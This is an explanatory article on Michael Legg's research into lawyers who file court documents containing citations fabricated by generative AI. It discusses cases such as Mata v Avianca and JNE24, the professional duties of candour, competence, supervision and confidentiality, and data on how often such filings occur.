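# Michael Legg on Generative AI, Fabricated Citations and Lawyers' Professional Duties

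## Who Michael Legg is and how invented cases reached the courts

Michael Legg is a professor of law at UNSW Sydney and director of its Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession (the Centre). Since March 2024 he has written, alone and with colleagues, about lawyers who file court documents citing nonexistent decisions. These fabricated citations come from generative AI (GenAI), software such as ChatGPT that produces text or other content in response to a prompt. Its output can sound factual but be false or invented, which is called hallucination. Legg focuses on the lawyers who sign these documents. He examines which professional duties they have breached, why others keep making the same mistake after years of publicity, and what courts, regulators and law schools could do about it.

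### Legg's post and his writings on the subject

Legg came to AI from civil litigation. UNSW's staff page *Professor Michael Legg* lists his two fields as complex litigation, including class actions, and the effect of technology on the legal profession and the courts. He has 25 years' experience with Australian and US law firms and is admitted to practise in Australia and New York. He and Felicity Bell, now the Centre's deputy director, published the book *Artificial Intelligence and the Legal Profession* in 2020, before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

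UNSW launched the Centre in late 2023. On UNSW's page *Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession*, Legg attributes its formation to technological disruption and worries about wellbeing and workplace culture, so AI was one concern among several. The Centre's researchers began searching court records for GenAI cases in February 2024, at first only to inform their other research and their teaching.

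Within weeks, on 13 March 2024, Legg and McNamara (2024) published the first piece, *AI is creating fake legal cases*, in The Conversation, a site where academics write journalism for general readers. They said that invented law was already reaching courtrooms and that Australian courts needed rules for it. Vicki McNamara is the Centre's senior research associate. Their five-page article "Generative AI, Fake Law and Professional Guidance", in the June 2024 issue of the *Australian Law Journal*, is about what UNSW's notice *Technology and the Law* (2024) calls the "concerning rise" of fake and inaccurate citations. Later that year, Legg published "'Fake it 'til you Make it' – Not with AI and the Courts" in the same journal, with a subtitle that presents lawyers' duties as protections for the administration of justice. He wrote it alone, so it is the first place to look for his own view of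 those duties.

The subject widened in 2025. On 29 September Legg, again writing alone, discussed self-represented litigants (parties who conduct a case without a lawyer) in The Conversation and the risk that relying on AI could cost them money or lose them the case. The fullest academic treatment appeared that year in the *University of New South Wales Law Journal*. In *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Legg, McNamara and Alimardani (2025) examine why people file unchecked AI output and compare education, certification, sanctions and prohibition as responses. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), published in November by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, reviews 520 cases from ten countries. Its findings and recommendations are presented as the Centre's rather than as Legg's own. A 2026 article by Legg and Song covers a different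 subject, the competing demands on lawyers to practise, manage and lead.

### How a language model invents a case

A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which. It builds its reply to a prompt piece by piece, each time picking a probable continuation of the text so far. CAUL's open textbook chapter *Ethical and Professional Responsibility Considerations* explains that the result is the most likely combination of words, which is not necessarily the correct answer.

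Case citations are unusually easy to imitate because their form is regular. An American citation gives the names of the parties, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a law report series, a page number, the court and the year. A model trained on thousands of them can produce a new one with every element in the right place. Unless the software also looks the case up in a database, nothing checks whether the cited page contains a decision.

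One example comes from the New York case *Mata v Avianca*, in which a lawyer had asked ChatGPT for authorities. It produced *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), supposedly a 2019 ruling of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The trial judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), found in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that the citation leads to a decision of another court and that the docket number belongs to a different case. Two of the three judges named on the opinion sit on the Eleventh Circuit, and the third sits on the Fifth. The fake opinion cited other decisions, some invented and some real but irrelevant. One was *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237. The real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217. The fake citation shares little with it beyond the name and the number 516, which is roughly what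 one would expect from a system that recombines familiar fragments.

Legg and McNamara describe hallucination as the model's attempt to "fill in the gaps" when its training data is inadequate or flawed. That explanation is adequate for a newspaper reader, but it mainly blames the data. Better data should reduce the number of errors, but the model would still generate true and false citations in the same way.

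The wording of a request also affects what ChatGPT produces. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who used ChatGPT in *Mata*, first told it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, then asked for cases in which courts had held this. ChatGPT produced text of the kind he had requested. A conventional legal database might well have returned nothing, which would have suggested to him that the argument lacked support.

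### Why courts depend on lawyers to state the law

In a common law system, judges develop the law case by case, building on earlier decisions. Whether a precedent exists, and what the judges in it held, can therefore settle a dispute. Judges normally weigh the authorities that each side's lawyers put forward rather than research every point from scratch, so a false authority enters where the court relies most on someone else's work. *ChatGPT is not a paralegal*, an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, treats this reliance as a constitutional matter because lawyers are officers of the court, owe their primary duties to it, and do work it needs to function.

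A citation that takes seconds to invent takes much longer to disprove. In *Mata* the airline's lawyers searched for the cases, the court ran its own search, and the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit had to confirm that *Varghese* was not one of that court's rulings. Judge Castel also noted that a client may lose the benefit of arguments based on genuine precedent, that judges find their names on opinions they never wrote, and that a future litigant might defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

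Invented cases also spread. The lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm accidentally listed three of the fake decisions as authorities in their own brief, though they caught the mistake themselves. In *Khoury v Kooij*, in Queensland in September 2025, a self-represented litigant cited several non-existent cases. The Centre quotes the judge's decision to strike the fake cases' names from the published reasons so that AI systems with access to those reasons would not repeat them.

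### *Mata v Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in a New York state court in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. Avianca moved the case to federal court. Schwartz was not admitted to practice there, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, became the lawyer of record while Schwartz kept doing the work.

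On 13 January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as out of time. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, allows two years for such a suit. Mata's lawyers argued in their 1 March reply that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit, and that Mata had in any case sued within New York's three-year limit. LawNext (2025) published a copy of the reply.

Schwartz had written that reply. The firm paid for a research service, Fastcase, but its subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from press reports and family, and thought it was what he later called a "super search engine". He had only extracts of the decisions it gave him, and he quoted from those. LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury after reading it for style, but he had not looked up any of the cases in it.

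Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March. They named seven decisions they could not find, and said the few they had found did not support the points they were cited for. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither of them withdrew the filing or offered an explanation.

On 11 and 12 April, after a search of its own, the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. He obtained more time by falsely writing that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. On 25 April LoDuca swore an affidavit, which Schwartz had again drafted, attaching purported copies or extracts of all but one of the decisions. Castel found the legal analysis in *Varghese* to be "gibberish". On 4 May he ordered LoDuca to show why the court should not sanction him. Schwartz did not admit until 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's challenge, that cases in the filing came from ChatGPT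 and were bogus. The lawyers and their firm eventually conceded that six of the decisions did not exist.

Rule 11 of the US federal civil procedure rules requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before presenting a legal argument. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing, after which the court could have punished conduct that was merely unreasonable. Because Castel raised the matter himself, he had to apply a stricter standard and find subjective bad faith, which means more than carelessness. A lawyer meets that standard by knowingly making a false statement or by deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact he strongly suspects.

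Castel found separately that each man had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing, had sworn to the April affidavit without any basis, and had lied about the vacation. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. He had also told the court that ChatGPT only supplemented his research, when it was the sole source of his substantive arguments. Castel remarked that sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable, and that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth in March or April. The firm rejected the finding in a statement reported in CBS News' *Lawyers fined for filing bogus case law created by ChatGPT*, calling the episode a good faith mistake about a technology that nobody there had thought could invent cases.

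On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a single penalty of US$5,000, for which the two lawyers and the firm were jointly liable. He also ordered them to send the ruling to Mata and to each judge falsely identified as the author of a fake opinion. He did not order an apology, reasoning that a compelled apology is not sincere. He kept the penalty low after taking into account the lawyers' remorse, their clean disciplinary records, the heavy publicity and the training the firm had already arranged.

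### Did the fake citations lose Mata his case?

Legg and McNamara write that once the error came to light the court dismissed the client's case, sanctioned the lawyers and fined them. The order of events is right, but a reader would naturally and wrongly conclude that Mata lost because of the fake cases. Castel dismissed the claim because it was out of time, in a separate opinion issued the same day as the sanctions. He held that the Convention's two-year limit applied instead of New York's three years, that it had run out in 2021, and that a bankruptcy could not pause it. Avianca had raised this defence some seven weeks before anyone filed a fabricated citation. Dismissal as a punishment had been a real possibility, since Castel warned in April that he would dismiss the action if LoDuca failed to produce the decisions.

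Their account is also kinder to the lawyers than the judgment is. They describe people who did not know that ChatGPT could hallucinate and failed to check. That may be a fair description of Schwartz on 1 March, though the evidence is mixed even for that date. He testified that he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, and his evidence leaves open whether he had already searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. The description does not fit the lawyers' conduct in the following weeks, on which the finding of bad faith largely rests. *Mata* is therefore strong evidence about candour, the duty not to mislead a court, but rather weak evidence that fabricated citations cause clients to lose their cases.

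In Legg and McNamara's second American example, the invented cases came from the client, Michael Cohen, who was formerly Donald Trump's lawyer. By their account, Cohen gave his own lawyer cases generated by another chatbot, Google Bard, believing they were real and expecting the lawyer to check them. The lawyer put them in a brief to a federal court without checking them. A rule aimed only at lawyers' own use of AI would have missed the problem, because the lawyer who filed the citations had not used a chatbot to find them.

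### Who disciplines lawyers in Australia

Australia regulates lawyers by state and territory, not through a single national body. The Supreme Court of each state and territory admits lawyers to practice and can remove them from the roll. Complaints about conduct ordinarily go to a regulator in the lawyer's jurisdiction, such as the Legal Services Commissioner in New South Wales or the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner, and serious ones can end in a disciplinary tribunal or the Supreme Court.

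A judge who finds a fabricated citation can disregard the document or make a personal costs order, which requires the lawyer rather than the client to pay the legal costs that the lawyer's conduct caused. The judge can also make a regulatory referral, which sends the question of professional misconduct to the body that licenses and disciplines the lawyer. The Centre reports that Australian courts now commonly withhold the lawyer's name when the purpose of the referral is to protect the public rather than to punish. The regulator then investigates separately, and the court's published reasons may contain little about the episode. In October 2025 the South Australian Employment Tribunal issued a media release announcing one such referral over fake cases, but the matter had still not appeared in official case records when the Centre finished its report.

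Castel had the same option in New York. He listed a referral to the disciplinary authorities among the sanctions open to him but did not make one, as the US legal news site Above the Law noted at the time.

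## The duties Legg says already apply: candour, competence, supervision and confidentiality

To discipline a lawyer over a fabricated citation, a court or regulator has to name a duty the lawyer broke. Legg argues that the existing duties are enough. The Centre says in its report that courts expect lawyers who use AI to comply with duties that existed before it, including the duty not to mislead the court and the duties of competence, independence and supervision. For a more detailed treatment, it cites Legg's September 2024 article "'Fake it 'til You Make It' – Not with AI and the Courts", listed in Thomson Reuters' *Australian Law Journal update* (2024).

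The case for this view is strong because the duties apply to whatever a lawyer puts before a court, however the lawyer produced it. Courts can therefore act without waiting for a parliament to define AI, and the same duties will cover future tools. Judges have reasoned similarly. In *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship*, a migration case from August 2025, Judge Arran Gerrard treated placing false authorities before the court as the wrong, rather than the initial reliance on AI. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GPN-AI)* is a practice note, meaning a court's published instructions on how to prepare and run cases. Since April 2026 it has required people who use GenAI to comply with their existing legal and professional responsibilities.

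Legg's subtitle ties the duties to the administration of justice. Under rule 3.1 of the Law Council of Australia's *Australian Solicitors Conduct Rules* (2026), which every state and territory has adopted, a solicitor's duty to the court and the administration of justice is "paramount", so it overrides any inconsistent duty. The Law Council of Australia's *Australian Solicitors’ Conduct Rules—Commentary* (2026) explains that this duty protects a public interest and applies even when it disadvantages the client or conflicts with the client's instructions. A client who wants to save money on research therefore cannot permit a lawyer to file unchecked citations. A fake authority usually harms both the court and the client, but the ranking becomes important once the lawyer discovers the mistake, because the client might prefer that nobody mention it.

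Solicitors deal with clients and prepare cases, while barristers mainly argue them in court and have their own conduct rules. Under the NSW Bar Association's *Barristers Rules*, barristers' paramount duty is also to the administration of justice. The Law Council of Australia notes that solicitors' and barristers' rules share ethical principles for court work.

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* cites a census by the state's legal regulator in which 96 per cent of lawyers agreed that their use of AI must comply with their professional obligations, while 80.3 per cent saw a risk in insufficient guidance on responsible use. Lawyers can hold both views because a general duty leaves them to work out what counts as an adequate check. Courts have also added requirements that the old duties did not clearly include. For instance, the Federal Court's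 practice note requires disclosure when someone has used GenAI to summarise the information on which a witness relies. Legg's position allows for such additions, and he and McNamara had called for court rules.

### Candour when the lawyer did not know

The Law Council of Australia finds the idea of a "duty of candour" in several of the solicitors' rules, though the rules never use the term. One is rule 4.1.2, which requires honesty in all dealings in legal practice. The most direct is rule 19.1, under which a solicitor "must not deceive or knowingly or recklessly mislead the court". Under rule 19.2, a solicitor who learns that a statement to the court was misleading must take all necessary steps to correct it as soon as possible.

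A lawyer who cites a case represents to the judge that it exists and supports the argument. A fabricated citation is therefore misleading, but that alone does not establish a breach of rule 19.1, because most lawyers who file one believe it is real and so do not mislead the court knowingly. Recklessness ordinarily involves taking a known risk, so it does not obviously describe a lawyer who had no idea that chatbots invent cases. Earlier English practice supports this narrow reading. *Bossing the rules*, a guide by the law firm RPC, explains that under a former English rule in the same words, a solicitor who inadvertently misled a court committed no breach but had to correct the error on discovering it.

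Ignorance is becoming a weaker excuse for lawyers who file fabricated citations. Murphy (2025), in the Federal Court judgment *Murray on behalf of the Wamba Wemba Native Title Claim Group*, wrote that GenAI's capacity to fabricate information is "now widely appreciated". A lawyer who knows this and files the output unchecked has arguably been reckless. But proving what a particular lawyer knew can be difficult, and courts have had easier ways to hold these lawyers to account.

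One option is to rely on a broader duty than the one in rule 19.1. Rule 2.2 confirms that the conduct rules apply in addition to the common law, and judges have described the duty to the court without requiring knowledge or recklessness. In *Valu*, decided in January 2025, the judge said the duty includes ensuring that the court is not misled "even if unintentionally". Gerrard likewise treated placing false authorities before the court as the breach.

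Courts and regulators can also rely on the duty of competence, which requires no finding about honesty. Rule 4.1.3 requires solicitors to deliver legal services "competently, diligently and as promptly as reasonably possible". Unsatisfactory professional conduct, the less serious of two disciplinary categories, includes work below the standard of competence and diligence that the public can expect of a reasonably competent practitioner. Sincere trust in ChatGPT is not a defence to that charge. A substantial or consistent failure to meet the standard can amount to professional misconduct, the more serious category.

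*Mistake and professional misconduct* (2022), training material from the law firm HWL Ebsworth, advises that very few complaints of negligence fall into either category. Its example is stamp duty, a tax on documents. A lawyer who does not know that a contract needs stamping before registration lacks competence, but one who knows this and miscalculates the duty may be negligent without deserving discipline. By the same reasoning, mistyping a page number is a slip, but citing a case without opening it is closer to not knowing about stamping, because the lawyer has left out a basic part of the work.

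The duty to correct applies even to lawyers who made the original error innocently. In *Mata* the worst conduct came in the ten weeks after the airline's challenge. Lawyers must also follow the rules on communicating with the court when they correct an error. Under rule 22.5 a solicitor generally needs the opponent's consent to communicate with the court about a matter of substance in the opponent's absence. The Centre reports that the lawyers in *Valu* and *JNE24* emailed amended submissions to the court without the other side's consent.

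### Competence and the failed check in *JNE24*

The lawyer in *JNE24*, who practised in Western Australia, filed submissions with four citations that either matched no identifiable case or did not appear to support his client's arguments. According to Neilson (2025), in *‘Legal principles are not slogans’*, he first told the court that he had researched the cases through the internet, books and articles and must have misapplied them. Gerrard did not accept this and, according to the legal news site Justinian, ordered an affidavit explaining how the lawyer had generated the submissions.

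In the affidavit, the lawyer said that he had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find authorities and improve his arguments, and then Microsoft Copilot to validate the submissions. He admitted that he had become overconfident and wrongly assumed that AI output was inherently reliable. That may explain the original filing, which was a failure of competence, but not why he first described a conventional search. That description raises a question of candour unrelated to how AI works.

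He had checked his work, but in a way the Centre rejects outright. It says lawyers must verify legal information against primary, authoritative sources, not with another AI model. A chatbot without access to the judgments can assess only whether a citation looks right, and fabricated citations usually do. The Federal Court of Australia warns that GenAI, if asked, may confirm that inaccurate information is accurate. A second tool may still catch some errors, and one connected to a case database can find the judgment, which the lawyer then reads to verify the citation. On this reading, the Centre's rule allows lawyers to use AI to look for problems, but not to rely on it to confirm that there are none.

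Gerrard expected lawyers to do much more than confirm that a case exists. He found the lawyer's statement that he should have verified the citations "somewhat simplistic". A lawyer must review each case to make sure it is authority for the principle. The lawyer must also find out whether a higher court has overturned the case or distinguished it (declined to apply it because the circumstances differ), and consider how the principle applies to the client's facts. These duties are not specific to AI, which supports Legg's view that existing duties suffice. Removing every fake case from a document would not be enough to meet them, because a real case cited for something it did not decide can also mislead a judge and is probably harder to notice.

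The Federal Court's practice note sets a similar standard. The person responsible for a document must have confirmed that the authorities exist and support the proposition stated, that the evidence exists, and that any chronology is accurate. The court also expects a basic understanding of GenAI's capabilities, limitations and risks. The Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner's *Statement on the use of artificial intelligence in Australian legal practice* adds that clients will want advice about AI from their lawyers, which is another reason to acquire that knowledge.

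The Centre lists independence as a separate duty, but it overlaps with competence here. Under rule 17.1, a solicitor appearing in court must exercise independent judgment and not act as the client's "mere mouthpiece". The rule was written with people in mind, but a lawyer who files a chatbot's argument without assessing it also fails to exercise independent judgment.

Gerrard did not name the lawyer, but referred him to the Legal Practice Board of Western Australia and ordered him to personally pay A$8,371.30 in costs. The lawyer also refunded his client's costs in full. The client's case never reached its final hearing, because the applicant's side had filed a notice of discontinuance a fortnight earlier.

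### Supervision of a junior in *Murray*

Rule 37.1 requires the solicitor with designated responsibility for a matter to exercise "reasonable supervision" over the solicitors and other employees working on it. The rule covers AI through the people who use it, because software is not an employee.

*Murray* concerned an Aboriginal group's native title claim, which sought legal recognition of traditional rights over land. An inexperienced solicitor at the claimants' firm, Massar Briggs Law, had to prepare footnotes citing anthropological and historical reports. She was working outside the office without access to the reports, so she searched for them on Google Scholar and, after some consideration, cited the first result. She later copied many of the footnotes into a second document. First Nations Legal & Research Services, which had to produce the cited documents, searched its own database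 and public ones and concluded that most of the documents did not exist.

Murphy thought the false references probably came from GenAI, "possibly associated with Google Scholar". The solicitor could not reproduce her results, so the exact source remains uncertain. The references were to reports, not court decisions, but Murphy applied the same overriding duty to the court.

The failure of supervision was easier to establish. Jason Briggs, the principal solicitor, knew of no one who had checked the work, although the firm had copies of the real documents in its office. Murphy found that the junior had not taken enough care, and that her inexperience and Briggs's lack of systems for supervising and checking her work had contributed to the error.

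Murphy left the junior unnamed and did not refer the solicitors to the regulator. He noted that the firm had addressed the problem as soon as it learned of it and that both solicitors had apologised or expressed regret. He considered publishing his reasons sufficient censure. But he ordered the firm to pay the costs that its use of AI had caused the other parties, on an indemnity basis. Such an order usually covers more of a party's actual spending than an ordinary costs order. This seems fairer than making the firm's most junior solicitor pay, because the firm could have arranged a check.

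Senior lawyers can expect closer questioning about such arrangements. In *May v Costaras*, in August 2025, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, Andrew Bell, endorsed an English court's statement that leaders in the profession must take measures to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and complies with their duties when using AI. In the same passage, reproduced in the Queensland bar's journal, Hearsay, the English court said it would in future inquire whether leaders had done so. The Centre recommends a written verification checklist, a log of AI use for each matter, and human review followed by senior sign-off for any legal document on which AI was used.

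### Counsel's responsibility in *DPP v GR*

A second reviewer helps only if they open the sources. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR*, barristers and solicitors on both sides could have found the false material but missed it. The Associated Press reported that the case concerned a teenager charged with murder. Meredith (2025), in *Bipartisan Submissions in a Criminal Trial Infected with Hallucinating AI*, reproduces Justice James Elliott's account of what happened.

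Elliott, a judge of the Supreme Court of Victoria, had asked the parties about his power to hold GR in a youth justice facility. On 5 August 2025 the defence solicitors filed submissions on behalf of both sides that cited non-existent cases and included made-up quotations from a parliamentary speech and an official report. The judge's staff could not find some of this material and asked for copies. GR's senior counsel replied the same morning that the citations were wrong, apologised and took full responsibility. The Centre records, however, that the instructing solicitors had prepared the document.

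The defence explained that it had checked the initial citations, found them accurate and wrongly assumed that the later ones were too. The accuracy of the first citations was poor evidence about the others, since a language model can produce real and invented citations in the same answer. The prosecution agreed with the conclusion, so it had not checked the references. Defence counsel then filed revised submissions that referred to legislation that did not exist, and again neither side's counsel had reviewed them properly. The hearing ran into a second day.

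Under rule 19.3, a solicitor does not mislead the court simply by failing to correct an opponent's error. The prosecution in *GR* was in a weaker position, because it had approved the first document as a joint one, and Elliott required both sides to account for it. A lawyer who agrees with the result of an argument still needs to check the authorities behind it. Rule 29.1 also specifically requires solicitors who prosecute to assist the court with adequate submissions of law.

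Elliott wrote that counsel must take "full and ultimate responsibility" for submissions, and that using AI is unacceptable unless someone independently and thoroughly verifies what it produces. He said the same applies to solicitors who produce or file court documents. According to another article in Hearsay, a barrister's duty is personal, and when senior and junior counsel appear together, the court can expect each to be responsible for preparing and presenting the case. Barristers bear this responsibility even without a supervision rule like the solicitors' rule 37.1. A barrister therefore cannot shift responsibility for a fabricated citation to the solicitor who drafted the document.

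Elliott accepted the apology. The part of his judgment about AI contains criticism but no regulatory referral or costs order. That was a lighter outcome than in *JNE24*, even though these lawyers had filed false material twice. They admitted using AI on the day the court questioned the citations. Their prompt candour is the clearest difference between the two cases, though Elliott did not give it as a reason for the outcome.

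### Confidentiality, public chatbots and enterprise tools

Lawyers can breach the duty of confidentiality without filing anything. Under rule 9.1 a solicitor must not disclose a client's confidential information to anyone except the firm's own solicitors and employees, barristers, and others whom the firm or an associated entity engages to deliver or administer legal services for the client. Rule 9.2 allows exceptions, including where the client expressly or impliedly authorises the disclosure. The equivalent provisions for barristers begin at rule 114 of the *Legal Profession Uniform Conduct (Barristers) Rules 2015*, as published by Western Australian Legislation.

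A lawyer who pastes a client's statement into a public chatbot sends it to the company that runs the service, which the firm has probably not engaged to work on the client's case. The Federal Court of Australia warns that information entered into a generally accessible tool may become available to other people, and that users may not know where it goes or how the provider uses it. A lawyer who uploads the statement without the client's authority is likely to breach rule 9.1 immediately, and verifying the chatbot's answer afterwards does not undo the disclosure.

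Organisations buy enterprise tools for their own use, usually under a contract that limits what the supplier may do with the data. The Federal Court accepts that closed systems may carry a lower risk of inadvertent disclosure. Depending on the arrangement, a supplier might also fall within rule 9.1 as someone the firm engages to help deliver legal services. The Law Council of Australia, discussing outsourcing and technology generally, points to guidance that firms cannot delegate their professional obligations to a third party. Firms need to investigate the supplier's security, consider the law of any foreign country involved and obtain the client's informed consent. The Centre advises lawyers to avoid uploading sensitive, private or client-identifying data to AI tools and to understand how public and enterprise products differ.

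Even a closed system carries some risk. When a court compels a party to hand over documents, the lawyers who receive them generally may use them only for that case. The Federal Court's practice note warns that a lawyer may breach this obligation by entering such material into a confidential tool and later using the output for another purpose. A firm would run that risk if it built a private AI archive from its opponents' documents and drew on it for other clients, even if nobody outside the firm ever saw the archive.

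An AI tool with better privacy can still produce inaccurate output. The Law Society of Western Australia's *Using AI, your questions answered* warns that chatbots built into legal practice management systems can also hallucinate, and in *Dayal* the fictitious cases came from an AI tool inside legal software.

Legg's position on confidentiality has less support from court decisions than his position on the other three duties. An upload of client information was not the deciding issue in any of the five cases involving lawyers that the Centre summarises. That is only weak evidence that such uploads are rare, because an opponent can discover a fake case by searching for it, while a filed document normally doesn't show what its author typed into a chatbot. Checking a confidential draft with a second company's chatbot can also make the exposure worse, because the lawyer has then disclosed the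 draft to two companies and still has not verified the citations.

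## Why lawyers still file invented cases, and whether checking is enough

Lawyers have kept filing fabricated citations even though their existing duties forbid it. The Centre's dataset partly shows who is responsible, and Legg and his co-authors have tried to explain why the filings continue.

### What the Centre counted

The Centre's report, *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout*, covers 520 cases from 1 January 2023 to 30 September 2025. The United States accounts for 319, Australia for 87, Canada for 57 and the United Kingdom for 31. The rest come from New Zealand, India, South Africa, Ireland, Singapore and Hong Kong. McNamara led the research, according to the Centre's media release (2025). The researchers counted a case only if a judgment, order or other official record noted confirmed or suspected use of GenAI to prepare a party's material, which excluded incidents known only from news reports.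 Because the definition includes harmless use, 520 is not a count of fabricated citations.

Self-represented litigants account for 68 of the 87 Australian cases and lawyers for only 10. The other nine involve people such as expert witnesses. Across all ten jurisdictions, 351 cases involve self-represented litigants and 139 involve lawyers. Lawyers account for about 27 per cent of all cases in the dataset but 11 per cent of the Australian ones. The records may explain some of that gap. The Centre warns that official reports may understate the number of lawyers, partly because courts protect their anonymity.

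The Centre describes four overlapping kinds of misuse, taken from the article by Legg and colleagues. Fake or incorrect citations and case summaries are the best known. Parties also make flawed legal arguments based on unverified output, file documents with procedural defects, and flood courts and opponents with long, often irrelevant material. All four problems existed before ChatGPT, though the Centre thinks GenAI amplifies them. Failure to verify is a key cause of the bad citations and arguments, but less so of the other two problems. For example, a litigant could check every sentence of a 300-page submission and still burden the court with irrelevant material.

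Nobody can calculate from this dataset how common AI misuse is, because an opponent or a court official may catch a fake case before the hearing, the judge may see no reason to mention it, or nobody may notice. Access also differs between countries, since the American PACER system opens federal court filings to the public, whereas many Australian courts publish only selected decisions. The dataset also cannot be used to conclude that self-represented litigants are more careless than lawyers, since it does not record how many people in each group use AI without trouble. Lee (2026) gives the same warning in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* about a British collection in which litigants without lawyers account for 64 per cent of entries and lawyers for 18 per cent.

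Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a larger and more current count. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. His count, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers dozens of countries and generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Comparing his total with the Centre's therefore does not give a rate of growth.

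Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 do suggest a decline, from 462 cases to 435, then 376, then 117 with more than five weeks of the fourth quarter left. He largely credits better AI models and tools. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. His total rose by 879 after 17 May, but the quarterly figures suggest only about 700 new cases in that time, so he is probably still adding older ones. The errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. These are harder to spot than invented cases.

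### Ignorance, automation bias and verification drift

Legg and colleagues attribute the misuse of GenAI partly to two psychological tendencies, automation bias and verification drift. Automation bias means trusting a machine's output more than it deserves. Verification drift occurs when someone gradually goes from checking AI output carefully to trusting it because it reads well. A lawyer with automation bias may never check the output, whereas one who drifts knows the danger and checks carefully at first.

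Some lawyers have given a simpler explanation. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly said they had not known that AI could fabricate information, or had thought of it as a legal database. Schwartz's "super search engine" is one example. The solicitor in *Dayal* also admitted using an AI research tool without understanding how it worked. A clear warning might have been enough for these lawyers, but it is less likely to help someone who has already heard it and drifted.

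A 2025 census of Victorian lawyers suggests that many had missed at least some of the warnings. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals* reports that 36.7 per cent of respondents used AI in their practice. The commission's chapter *Promoting awareness and education to support safe use of AI* reports that only 29.1 per cent had read the Victorian Supreme or County Court's AI guidelines by April 2025. This is only indirect evidence of ignorance, since a lawyer can know about hallucination without having read either court's guidelines.

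The direct evidence about practising lawyers comes mostly from what they told judges afterwards. The lawyer in *JNE24* admitted overconfidence. In *GR*, the defence assumed that later citations were as sound as the ones it had checked, which is very close to verification drift. Time pressure is another cause. The solicitor in *Valu*, who had filed ChatGPT's invented citations and quotations, blamed time constraints and poor health. These explanations deserve some caution because the lawyers gave them while facing criticism or discipline, and overconfidence is less embarrassing to admit than laziness. They also come only from lawyers whose errors someone noticed.

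### The Wollongong study

Armin Alimardani, Legg's co-author, coined the term verification drift after studying law students at the University of Wollongong, work he describes in LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. Of the 72 students in an elective on law and emerging technologies, 28 let him include their assignments. The assignment was a government policy submission on the ethical and legal implications of autonomous vehicles, according to the university's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale*. Alimardani encouraged the students to use AI, ran practical sessions on prompting, AI's limitations and verification, and gave feedback. He also required each student to submit a reflective note on how they had used the tools.

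Many students used AI well, for instance to improve the structure of their arguments, but several ignored the training. Wholly fabricated sources were rare. More often, a student cited a real source for a claim it did not contain. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten urban cars, but the source's figure applied only to "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another gave the correct tonnage moved by self-driving mining trucks but attached it to a year that was not in the source.

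Alimardani missed several of these errors at first and found them only after spending hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source. He doubts he would have done so without the study. This is good evidence that checking is hard even for an expert who is looking for mistakes.

The evidence for drift itself is weaker. Alimardani's *Borderline disaster* (2025), the peer-reviewed article on the study, concludes in its abstract that instruction and guided practice may not be enough to prevent overreliance on AI, and the results support that conclusion. Alimardani offers drift as one possible reason. He examined finished assignments and the students' own notes but did not observe how their checking changed as they worked, so a student who drifted would look much like one who ran out of time or never intended to check. The whole class was trained, so there was no untrained group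 for comparison. The students also had no client, opponent or licence to worry about.

The evidence for the causes that Legg and his co-authors propose varies. Practising lawyers' own accounts support time pressure, the evidence for drift comes mainly from students, and automation bias is a general psychological idea applied to litigation. Research on how lawyers check is beginning to appear. Li, Liu and Guo (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers about how they verify facts, but in work outside litigation.

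### Does checking cancel the time saved?

The Centre concludes that lawyers can adopt AI in an "ethical, responsible and productive" way, given time, education, governance and accountability. It sees uses in drafting, summarising complex material and brainstorming strategy. In LSJ's *Generative AI uses and abuses in litigation*, McNamara expects appropriate use to make lawyers more efficient and benefit clients. Legg and colleagues also hope the justice system can benefit from GenAI if it deals with the misuse.

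Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Auckland, doubts that careful lawyers gain much. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the need to verify AI output often cancels the efficiency it brings. Future Ready Lawyer's *The Verification-Value Paradox*, a podcast interview with him, reduces the idea to a subtraction:

net value of AI = time saved − cost of verifying its work

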